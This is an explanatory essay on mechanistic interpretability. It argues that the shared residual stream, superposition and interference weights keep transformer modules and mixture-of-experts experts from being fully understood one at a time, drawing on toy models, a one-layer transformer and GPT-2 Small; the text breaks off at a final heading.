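# Why a shared residual stream limits the inspection of modular transformers one module at a time

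## Modules, the residual stream and the claim under test

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. For each token, the network keeps a vector, which is a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer revises this vector, and the network uses the final version to predict the next token. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what happens inside those layers, whereas ordinary testing only measures how the finished model behaves.

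Nobody can understand a whole network at once, so researchers look for parts they can study one at a time. Transformers seem to offer such parts. Each layer consists of attention heads and a feed-forward block. Many recent models replace the single block with a set of "experts", feed-forward networks of which only a few run on any given token. Each head, block or expert is a module that researchers might inspect separately. Whether they can describe and check a module without analysing the rest of the network depends on how modules pass information to one another. In a transformer, they do this only through each token's vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel called the residual stream. Every module reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and the stream itself does no computing.

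### One token through one layer

Take the unfinished sentence "We need to address the elephant in the", a test case from Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*. The model should continue with "room". Follow the final "the". The model begins by looking up a starting vector for that token, and at this point the vector holds nothing about elephants. Then the attention heads of the first layer act. Each head compares the vector at "the" with the vectors at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and brings over a weighted mixture of information from those positions, some of it perhaps from "elephant". The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector. Next, the feed-forward block takes the updated vector, at this position only, transforms it and adds its own output. With x for the stream vector that enters the layer:

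x′ = x + Attn(x, and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

The second line uses x′ rather than x because the feed-forward block reads the stream after attention has written to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls these two lines over all layers. The stream vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the modules have written so far. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns that sum into one score (a logit) per vocabulary item, and "room" should get the highest score.

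A module can only add to the residual stream, not overwrite it. To remove information, a later module has to read it and add its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

Reading and writing are both linear operations. A simple feed-forward block multiplies the stream by a read matrix R, applies a nonlinear function f to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a write matrix W, so that FFN(x) = W f(Rx). If module 1 adds W₁a to the stream, module 2 receives R₂W₁a as part of its input, no matter how many layers separate them. Elhage and colleagues call the product R₂W₁ virtual weights. These weights measure how strongly module 2 picks up what module 1 wrote, as if the two were directly connected.

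These equations leave out normalisation. In practice, a module reads a rescaled copy of the stream. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. So if one module increases the stream vector's length, every later module reads the other modules' writes at a slightly smaller scale.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

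A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has N feed-forward networks E₁ to E_N and a router, a small linear map that picks k of them for each token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the standard form. With x now for the vector that enters the MoE layer, after attention has written:

s = Gx + b (one score per expert)

S = the k experts with the highest scores

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with j running over S only

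new x = x + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with i running over S

The matrix G has one row per expert, and an expert's score is the dot product of its row with the stream vector, plus a constant. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes the routing in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b step by step. Each of that model's 24 layers has 32 experts and runs 4 of them per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token.

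The sparsity is only in which experts run. Each chosen expert Eᵢ reads all d numbers of the same vector x and returns d numbers, and the weighted outputs are added in the same d coordinates. It is impossible to tell from the sum alone which expert contributed what. If one expert writes (3, 1) and another writes (−1, 2), the stream gains (2, 3), exactly as it would from a single expert that wrote (2, 3).

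The formula also couples experts within a layer, before any later module reads their output. An expert runs only if fewer than k others outscore it, and its weight depends on the scores of the others that run. If k = 2 and both chosen experts score 2, each gets weight 0.5. If the second expert's score then falls to 0 and it is still chosen, the first expert's weight rises to 0.88, although its own score and output have not changed.

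### Access, superposition and axes

People who call the stream "shared" and "dense" may mean any of three properties, and a stream can have some of them without the others.

One is access, meaning that every module can read and write every coordinate. The equations above guarantee this for a standard transformer. Access alone does little to hinder inspection. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes how theorists who build transformers by hand typically have each layer write only to coordinates that still hold zero. The network then resembles a simple program that sets each variable once and lets every later line read it, so a reader can still follow it line by line.

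A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in the stream. Superposition means that the model stores more features than the stream has dimensions. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. In a plane, three features can sit 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, a module that measures the stream along the second direction gets −½ instead of the correct 0. If the first and second are both active at strength 1, a module measures ½ for each of them and −1 for the third, which is absent. Some virtual weights exist only because feature directions overlap, and these are called interference weights.

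Elhage and colleagues gave a counting argument for expecting this. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream, and as many again will read from it in later layers. The argument shows that many neurons must share each dimension, but not how the model handles the sharing, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are widespread, but they can arise even when there are enough neurons for all the features.

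The third property concerns the axes. Nothing in the architecture gives coordinate 17 of the stream a meaning of its own, and a short calculation shows why. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Replace every stream vector x by Qx, every read matrix R by RQᵀ, and every write matrix W by QW. The router and the unembedding count as reads, and the table of starting vectors counts as a write. A module in the rotated model then computes

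(RQᵀ)(Qx) = Rx,

the same internal values as before, and after its write the stream holds

Qx + QW f(Rx) = Q(x + W f(Rx)),

which is just the rotated version of the old result. By induction every module does what it did before, and the model's outputs are identical. A feature that used to occupy coordinate 1 alone may now lie spread over a thousand coordinates. The virtual weights do not move, since R₂QᵀQW₁ = R₂W₁, and for this reason they are a safer object of study than the coordinates. Normalisation leaves the argument standing: a rotation preserves the vector's length, and the per-coordinate constants of RMSNorm can merge into the read matrices beforehand.

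The architecture leaves the axes of the residual stream arbitrary, but training may still favour some of them. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates stand out in trained models. It tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm Adam, which rescales its updates separately for each dimension, and rules out layer normalisation as the cause.

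Rotating one of the hand-built transformers shows that mixed coordinates and superposition are different properties. After the rotation, every coordinate is a mixture and the network looks entangled, but no feature overlaps with any other, and the inverse rotation undoes the mixing. A rotation can't remove superposition, because no rotation makes three directions in a plane mutually perpendicular.

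### The claim and its three questions

Herbst and colleagues studied 12 models, several of them with experts, and concluded that MoE models are "inherently interpretable at the expert level". On this view, one can label an expert with a sentence and then check the label. They allow, however, that features may lie in superposition across experts, and they warn that a short label can hide interactions between experts. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, start from the opposite view, that working out which component does what becomes intractable once all components write to one shared representation. They redesign the stream for that reason.

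Understanding a module covers at least three things: when the module acts (its activation condition), what vector it adds to the stream (its write), and what that vector changes in later modules and in the output (its downstream effect). Someone could know one of these without knowing the others, but both positions treat them as a single question.

For an expert, the activation condition is the set of stream vectors that put its score among the top k. We can compute this set from the router matrix, but it is harder to say which texts produce these vectors, because they depend on earlier modules. The write is gᵢEᵢ(x), which must be measured separately because a chosen expert may still output almost nothing. Herbst and colleagues therefore rank an expert's examples by the length of gᵢEᵢ(x) rather than by the router's weight alone.

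A module's downstream effect depends on its depth. Herbst and colleagues studied experts in OLMoE, a model with 16 layers. One expert promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. It sits at or near the top of the model, so hardly any modules come after it and its write goes almost directly to the logits. Another expert handles chemical suffixes such as "-amine" and sits near the bottom, so more than a dozen later layers can react to what it adds. The study tested experts' influence on the output by direct logit attribution, which multiplies a write by the unembedding matrix and so measures only the direct path to the logits.

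### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction between total and direct effects, which comes from causal analysis, to language models. A module's total effect is the change in the output when one alters its write and lets everything downstream respond. Its direct effect is the change when one alters its write but keeps every other module's write the same as in the intact run.

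Two modules are enough to distinguish these. Module A acts first and writes 2 along the direction that the output measures. Module B acts second, reads the stream and writes along the same direction. The starting vector contributes 0. Each effect is the drop in the output from removing A's write.

| What B writes | Output with A | Output without A | Direct effect of A | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
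| Always 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Minus half of what A wrote | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 if A's write is missing, otherwise 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One and a half times what A wrote | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Module A is the same in all four rows. Its activation condition and its write are the same too, and so is its direct effect, yet the total effect runs from 0 to 5. In general, if a is A's write and b(·) is B's write as a function of the stream, removing A takes away

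a + [b(x + a) − b(x)].

The first term belongs to A. The bracketed term is B's response, which cannot be computed without B. The second row is a mild form of what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and the third is self-repair.

### The argument against inspecting modules singly

The numbered steps below set out the case against the claim. The label after each step shows whether that step follows from the architecture or needs evidence from trained models.

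1. Modules in different layers can influence one another only through the stream, which each of them reads in full and adds to. (Architecture)
2. When a module acts and what it writes therefore depend on a sum that includes the writes of earlier modules. For an expert they also depend on the scores of the other experts in its layer. (Architecture)
3. A module's write can change the output through any later module that reads it. (Architecture)
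4. In trained models, modules use overlapping directions, so a module often cannot pick up one earlier write without catching parts of others. (Empirical)
5. In trained models, later modules change what they write by a substantial amount when an earlier write changes. (Empirical)
6. So a description of one module by itself leaves out part of its activation condition and part of its downstream effect. (Conclusion)

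*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the first premise as a formal proposition for standard transformers: the residual stream is the only channel between layers and also between token positions, because attention heads read the streams of earlier tokens. Premises 2 and 3 follow directly from the update equations.

But the first three premises establish only that modules *can* depend on each other. The hand-built transformers satisfy all three and remain readable. In ordinary software, a function's behaviour also depends on the arguments that other functions pass to it, but programmers can document functions one at a time because those arguments have stable meanings. The dispute is therefore over premises 4 and 5, and over whether the dependencies are regular enough for a short description to cover them. An expert's own weights determine its output for any input vector, so that function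 can still be studied in isolation. The argument concerns what the input and output directions mean.

The architecture allows either answer on premise 4. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, so two heads could easily write to separate subspaces and not interact. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) studied the inputs that routers send to each expert in six open MoE models. They fitted a 128-dimensional subspace to each expert's inputs and compared the distance between experts with the variation within a single expert. The ratio was close to one in all 18 layers they examined (median 0.97), whereas a clean division of the space would have put it well above one. The experts were not interchangeable, though, since replacing the chosen set with a comparable one increased the unexplained part of the token's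 vector by a median factor of 1.28. These results are good evidence that experts share directions on the input side, but they are only weak evidence about what experts write.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) raises a related difficulty, which is that a model's functions may not divide along module boundaries. In five models without experts, Li and Subramani identified the heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks. Knocking out a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's set, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding the sets. Single neurons were far more specific to a task, but few of them recurred across examples of the same task. Experts might prove more task-specific than whole blocks on such a test, since they are smaller and more selective.

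Premise 5 has the firmer support. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured the reaction b(x + a) − b(x), the bracket from the two-module example, for neighbouring layers in seven models without experts. The length of this reaction was 0.30 to 0.43 times that of the later layer's whole write at the start of training, or at the earliest saved version, and 0.52 to 0.80 times by the end. These ratios are not shares of the write, since its pieces can partly cancel. Subtracting the reaction from the stream damaged the models' predictions more than subtracting a random vector of equal length in all 35 comparisons across models and groups of two to six layers. Kim and Lim measured entire layers, attention and feed-forward together, so the figures for a single head or expert could be much smaller.

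Ablation experiments, which remove a part of a model and measure what changes, show the same dependence. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. At middle layers, later modules made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this compensation came from another attention layer that became more important, and some from late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the favoured answer's logit and now lowered it less. Normalisation can also offset part of the loss without any module contributing. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found that rescaling alone could offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied other models on another task and attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation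 they audited to normalisation, so the size of its contribution remains unsettled.

The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues also bears on how regular the reactions are. In four models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carry a little over half of the verdict. They then shifted that signal in steps, through neutral to its opposite, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed at every step. For 68 of them, the contribution changed almost linearly with a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights, units that already oppose the signal in the undisturbed model. On this account, removing a module lifts opposition that was already present rather than activating a replacement, as in the second row of the table.

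This partly helps anyone who wants short descriptions, because two numbers describe a straight line. The line's slope was also partly predictable from the weights. It rose with the alignment between the first neuron's write direction and the later unit's read directions, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But this prediction requires the weights of both units, so someone who inspects only the first can't make it.

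## Interference between modules in a one-layer language model

Premise 4, that modules in trained models use overlapping directions, is a claim about virtual weights. If the virtual weights between unrelated features were all zero, a module could read one feature and ignore the rest. Algebra shows when they cannot all be zero. Researchers at Anthropic have measured how much nonzero weights matter in small trained networks.

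### The virtual weight as a dot product

Suppose an earlier unit with activation a adds the vector aw to the stream, and a later unit reads the stream by taking its dot product with a vector r. The later unit receives

r·(x + aw) = r·x + a(r·w).

The virtual weight from the writer to the reader is r·w, one entry of the matrix R₂W₁. If it is zero, this write does not change the reader's input, however strong the write is.

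In a stream of d dimensions with n features, each feature i has a write vector wᵢ and a read vector rᵢ. Ideally, rᵢ·wᵢ = 1 and rᵢ·wⱼ = 0 for every other feature j. No choice of vectors achieves this if n exceeds d. More than d vectors in d dimensions are always linearly dependent, so c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ = 0 for some coefficients that are not all zero. If cₖ is one of the nonzero coefficients, the dot product of this sum with rₖ is cₖ, because every other term vanishes. But the sum is zero, so cₖ must also be zero, which is a contradiction.

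The unwanted weights also have a minimum size. The n × n table of virtual weights is the product of an n × d matrix and a d × n matrix, so its rank is at most d. In any such table with ones along the diagonal, the squares of all the entries add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal accounts for n of this, and the remainder falls on the n(n − 1) unwanted weights. Their mean square is therefore at least

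(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square unwanted weight is at least 0.20, compared with 1 for a wanted weight. With far more features than dimensions, this lower bound approaches 1/√d, which is only about 0.016 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. But small weights add up, because a reader receives a contribution from every active feature. Training can also produce a few large unwanted weights, since the bound doesn't limit individual weights from above. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys lower bounds on this kind of overlap.

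### A clean expert with an unclean connection

Return to the three features that sit 120 degrees apart in a plane:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Suppose an expert writes only feature 1, and a later module reads only feature 2, with r = w₂. The virtual weight between them is r·w₁ = −½, so when both features are present at strength 1, the reading is only ½, and a module with a threshold of 0.6 does not activate. Inspecting each one separately would not reveal this problem, because the expert's output always points along w₁ and the module's read vector matches its feature exactly.

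Choosing a different read vector does not solve the problem. The three write vectors sum to zero, so for any r that measures feature 2 correctly, the virtual weights from features 1 and 3 must add up to −1. For example, r = (0, 2/√3) removes the connection from feature 1 but strengthens the one from feature 3 to −1. In a three-dimensional stream, the features can be perpendicular, so both unwanted weights can be zero. The one-line description of the expert ("writes feature 1") and the description of the module would be the same in either stream.

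A non-zero virtual weight is not always harmful. When feature 1 is active alone, the module's reading is −½, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it. Shi and colleagues discuss the extreme case of two features in a single dimension, where the virtual weight between them is −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU units can still recover both features almost perfectly when the features are rare, because they seldom occur together, but a purely linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The harm from a virtual weight therefore depends on which features occur together and on what the reader does with its input. The router of an MoE layer compares its scores without first setting negative ones to zero, so a contribution of −½ to an expert's score can change which experts run.

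The same overlaps affect the weights between layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the term "weight superposition" for this effect. When a weight matrix connects feature i in one layer to feature j in the next, the connection from another feature k to feature l picks up that weight multiplied by the overlap of i with k and the overlap of j with l. If each layer has three features 120 degrees apart, an intended weight of 1 from feature 1 to feature 1 also creates a weight of (−½)(−½) = ¼ from feature 2 to feature 3.

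The assumption that an expert writes exactly one feature is already generous. In the same set of notes, Anthropic describes one-layer toy transformers that had to learn more three-token patterns than they had attention heads. A single head could not combine these patterns without errors, and training spread each pattern over at least two heads. The researchers concluded that studying a single head in isolation requires caution.

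### Toy models in which the right weights are known

To tell wanted from unwanted weights, one needs a network whose task is fully known. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, began with 100 features, each active 2% of the time. The network had to squeeze them through 20 dimensions and then reproduce them. Each feature should connect only to itself, so every other virtual weight is unwanted. The researchers trained the network twice from different random starting points and compared the weights. All the wanted weights were clearly positive in both versions, while the unwanted weights in one version bore no relation to those in the other. That is what one would expect if they come from the way a particular training run happened to pack the features, since the task was the same both times. (The researchers stopped training early because this gave a closer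 match to patterns in an earlier language model. In fully trained versions the interference was more structured, but it still differed between runs.)

They offered two main definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal weight, which is the weight the connection would have if every feature had its own dimension. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it lowers the network's loss (its prediction error) or leaves it unchanged. The definitions can disagree. Suppose a weight would ideally be 1, but training has shrunk it to 0.8. Under the first definition, the weight contains −0.2 of interference, but under the second it is entirely real because removing it increases the loss.

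A size threshold can remove interference weights only when they are smaller than the real weights. The researchers had already seen a feature in a one-layer language model, active on base64-encoded text, whose plausible and implausible connections overlapped in size. They reproduced this overlap with a harder task that had 128 inputs, 16 dimensions, and outputs that each depended on a few randomly chosen inputs from the same group of 16. The real and interference weights in this task overlapped strongly, so no size threshold could separate them.

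Olah and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them. A later replication makes the overlap more credible. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder model in *Matryoshka Attribution* and found the same pattern across a range of training settings, once they fixed the compressing matrix in advance.

### A trained transformer as a table of virtual weights

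In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied the question in a real but very small language model, a one-layer transformer they trained on English text and computer code. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream with 256 dimensions, four attention heads and a feed-forward block with 1,024 neurons.

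Because the neurons of such a block tend to be polysemantic, the researchers replaced them with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to imitate the block's output with features of which only a few are active at once. Theirs has 4,096 features. They then multiplied out every route through the stream. The inputs are the 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, which makes 5,120 in all, and these sizes fix the number of virtual weights in each family:

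| Family | What it connects | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | Current token or position to each output token | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | Transcoder feature to each output token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens to logits through attention | Attended token or position to each output token, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens to features | Current token or position to each feature | 21.0 million |
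| Tokens to features through attention | Attended token or position to each feature, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores | Each pair of tokens or positions, for each head | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the original number of parameters. The expansion gives each connection its own number without adding new behaviour, whereas they all share 256 dimensions in the original model.

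The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. When the text so far ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to that prediction: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the feed-forward block. Each path gives its highest score to a different token: "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the feed-forward block. "E" has the highest total score because all three paths score it fairly high. Someone who labelled each path by the token it promotes most would therefore miss the model's prediction.

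The largest single weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight changes the model's output, it makes the prediction worse. If training could have set this weight independently of the others, there would have been no reason to make it large.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use the loss-based definition of interference and split it into two measurements. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's influence on the output probabilities. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when someone removes the weight, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. For a weight v from a unit with activation s to output token j, the formulas are

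effectiveness = ½ v² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sv))) + sv if j is the correct token].

Here pⱼ is the probability the whole model assigns to token j, and E is the average over the text. Both measurements are in nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms.

For a weight with sv = 2 and a token j with pⱼ = 1%, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.0087 nats when j is wrong and raises it by 1.99 nats when j is right. The weight therefore helps on average if j is correct in more than about 0.43% of such cases. "utions" is never correct after "IN", so the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm. The harm is small in practice because other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The top two lead to "T" and "E", which are both sensible continuations.

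A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. For a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to Chinese punctuation and the opening bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights led to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. These two cases can't be told apart from the weights alone.

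Weights can be misleading about what activates a unit as well as about its effects. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code, mostly in repeated declarations, because of input from earlier code tokens through attention. Strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from activating on those tokens. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which on their own suggest that it tracks position in the text. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. The researchers had to combine the token, position and attention inputs, and measure them on real text, to find this.

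### Pruning, and why many weights remain

If most virtual weights were interference, one could delete them and interpret the rest. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats, and random guessing would give 8.32. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to a 1% drop in the typical probability of the correct token. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats. Pruning by size instead raised the loss far more at every level.

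Removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions became much worse.

A better filter would probably make little difference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and the share was still tens of percent when counting only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of these weights contribute very little. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of all weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that reaching 99% takes 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of removing many together.

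Turner and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the choice of units. Suppose a thousand tokens end words, another thousand begin them, and the model has learned that the second group tends to follow the first. Representing this regularity with one weight for each pair of tokens takes a million weights, all of which may be helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it would take about two thousand. Some of the transcoder's features are also polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too, so their connections mix several functions.

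Another possible reason is that overlap can be useful when features are correlated. Suppose two features always occur together at equal strength, and each has a write vector and a read vector of 1/√2 in a single dimension. A reader of the first feature receives ½ from that feature and ½ from the other, for the correct total of 1. Deleting the cross-connection as interference would reduce the reading to ½. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this kind of overlap in networks that compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. For instance, "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas".

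It is uncertain how far this applies to the one-layer transformer. Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered most clearly when 10,000 words shared 200 dimensions, and less clearly with 800 dimensions unless training also penalised large weights. The transformer's 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, a ratio closer to the 800-dimension case, and it was trained without that penalty.

### Whether a filter restores inspection of single modules

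Someone who defends module-level interpretability could accept all of this and still propose filtering out interference as noise, then inspecting modules one at a time. Filters have improved. Olah and colleagues tried simple scores based on a weight's size, its average effect, or how often the units at both ends are active together. On the rebuilt toy model, Arora and colleagues learned a ranking of the weights by testing which ones the network needed to keep its error low. This ranking identified the important weights much better than the simple scores did. With part of the interference removed, the network's error even fell below that of the original.

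But nobody can compute such a filter from one module alone. In the formulas for effectiveness and helpfulness, the weight v depends on the weights of both the writer and the reader, the activation s depends on the writer's input, and pⱼ is the output of the entire network. The learned ranking also comes from the whole network's error on data. A filter can still show which of a module's connections matter in this network and on these texts.

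The filter can also treat a weight differently when the module itself has not changed. If the rest of the network holds a token's probability at one in a million, a weight to that token is ineffective and the filter discards it. If a change elsewhere raises the probability to 10%, the same weight becomes about 90,000 times as effective. Unusual inputs could have a similar effect. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think interference can probably be ignored when checking a model's alignment, but say they are not fully convinced. If the hypothesis is right, a filter based on ordinary text would hide some of the connections that an attacker could exploit.

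Filtering also does not change the model itself. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is a product of matrices that also encode thousands of other connections, so no edit to the original parameters can remove that weight without affecting others.

The reply has some merit, because researchers who have run a filter over the whole model may be able to give each module a short list of the connections that matter. Others could then read that list without repeating the work, which would make modules easier to describe one at a time. To check the list, or update it after further training, someone would still have to run the whole model.

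### Limits of the evidence

The one-layer transformer is well suited to this kind of measurement. It has no normalisation, so each virtual weight is a fixed number, whereas in an ordinary model the rescaling varies from token to token. It also has no later layers whose output depends on what the feed-forward block writes. Larger models are harder to measure because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would have a hundred trillion pairs. There is also less evidence for larger models. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that never occurred together in millions of tokens, but nobody had measured how those weights affect the loss.

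Another limitation is that the transcoder reproduces the feed-forward block imperfectly. The researchers add its error back to the output without assigning it to any weight. This affects the figures for the whole model but not the "utions" example, which involves a connection between two tokens.

The model also has no experts. In an MoE model, a virtual weight from an expert's feature would act only on tokens that the router sends to that expert, and gᵢ would scale its effect. Selective routing might keep many interference weights from having any effect. It might also make some of them more damaging, since a small error in a router's score can replace one expert with another.

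## Whether an ordinary stream already contains separate subspaces

In the one-layer transformer, interference arose because many features shared few dimensions. But modules can share a stream without using the same part of it. If each module wrote to its own part and only the intended modules read from that part, it would be wrong to call the modules entangled, even though each has access to every coordinate. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the studies below, has some room for this, because its stream has 768 dimensions and each attention head works in only 64 dimensions.

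### What would count as a private channel

A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. In three dimensions, any line or plane through the origin is a subspace. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. When they are orthogonal, a module that reads only from one receives nothing written to the other. Because the stream's axes are arbitrary, a subspace need not line up with them, so researchers have to search for it.

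A subspace S is a private channel from module A to module B if it meets three conditions:

1. What A writes for B lies in S.
2. B reads S, so a change within S changes B's input.
3. Every other module after A ignores S.

A stricter test would also require that no other module writes to S, because otherwise B receives a mixture.

Suppose module A writes along (1, 0, 0), module B reads along the same direction, and module C reads along (0, 1, 0). The channel from A to B is private. If C instead reads along (0.1, 1, 0), a tenth of A's write leaks into C's input, even though A and B are unchanged. Inspecting only A and B is therefore not enough to verify the third condition.

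GPT-2 Small's 144 heads cannot each have a private 64-dimensional channel, because its 768-dimensional stream has room for only 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces of that size. Hundreds of one- or two-dimensional channels would fit. Even these would fail a strict test, because the unembedding has about 50,000 read vectors in 768 dimensions and so almost certainly reads every direction a little. In practice, saying that a module "ignores" a channel has to mean that it reads the channel much less than chance would predict.

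### Narrow channels between attention heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found channels this narrow in GPT-2 Small. They started from a circuit that earlier researchers had traced with prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In it, a "mover" head copies a name from the earlier text to the output. Four "inhibition" heads in earlier layers write a signal that lowers the mover head's attention to the repeated name.

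To measure how strongly one head reads what another writes, they used the composition score from Elhage and colleagues. With W for the writer's matrix and R for the reader's, it is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. RW is the table of virtual weights between the two heads, so C is the overall size of those weights relative to the sizes of the two matrices. It is zero exactly when every direction the reader uses is perpendicular to every direction the writer uses.

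For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably outscore random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore applied singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into 64 components that each read along one direction and write along one direction. A few components then stood out, including one in an inhibition head that scored five standard deviations above that head's average with the mover head. Removing the top component from one inhibition head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. Setting a component's output by hand could switch the mover head's attention between the first and second names, whatever the names were, which shows that the channel carries a name's position rather than the name itself.

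The researchers found a similar two-dimensional channel from a head that detects repeated tokens, and a one-dimensional channel in another small model, Pythia-160m. They found no such channel where an earlier head affects a later head's keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attract attention.

These channels satisfy the first two conditions but probably not the third. Several inhibition heads write to the same mover head, which also strongly reads components of four heads outside the known circuit. The choice of mover head made little difference to the results, which suggests that several heads read the same signals.

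A narrow channel can also become crowded as the number of items it must distinguish grows. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of items, repeated all but one of them, and asked for the missing one. Three inhibition components spanned a three-dimensional space in which different regions directed the mover head to different places in the list. At around nine or ten items, the regions became small and broke up. When the researchers chose the point in this space by hand, accuracy on three-item lists rose from 64% to 86%, but on eight-item lists it reached only about 51%.

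The directions come from the weights of two modules, a writer and a reader. The writer's matrix yields 64 candidates, and one needs the reader's matrix to see which of them matters. The researchers also knew which heads to compare only because others had already run the whole model.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extended the decomposition to feed-forward blocks and asked how many directions a task needs. They gave each direction in GPT-2 Small a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to keep predictions close to the original model's with as few active directions as possible. On the task with two names, about 9% of the directions gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. On choosing between "he" and "she", about 3% gave 75%, compared with 77% for the full model. The method did worse on predicting a year later than a given one, where the reduced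 model exactly matched the full model's prediction only a third of the time.

They also examined one head that helps copy names. One of its directions separated names from words for actions, another responded to names in general, and a third picked out the first token of the text. This is evidence for using directions rather than heads as the unit of study, and Ahmad, Joshi and Modi conclude that transformer computations are "not strictly modular". It does not show that different heads keep to different subspaces, because the study analysed each matrix independently, and singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular directions within a matrix, whether or not the functions are separate. The study also identified the important directions using masks trained on the behaviour of the whole model.

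### Scoring every pair of modules

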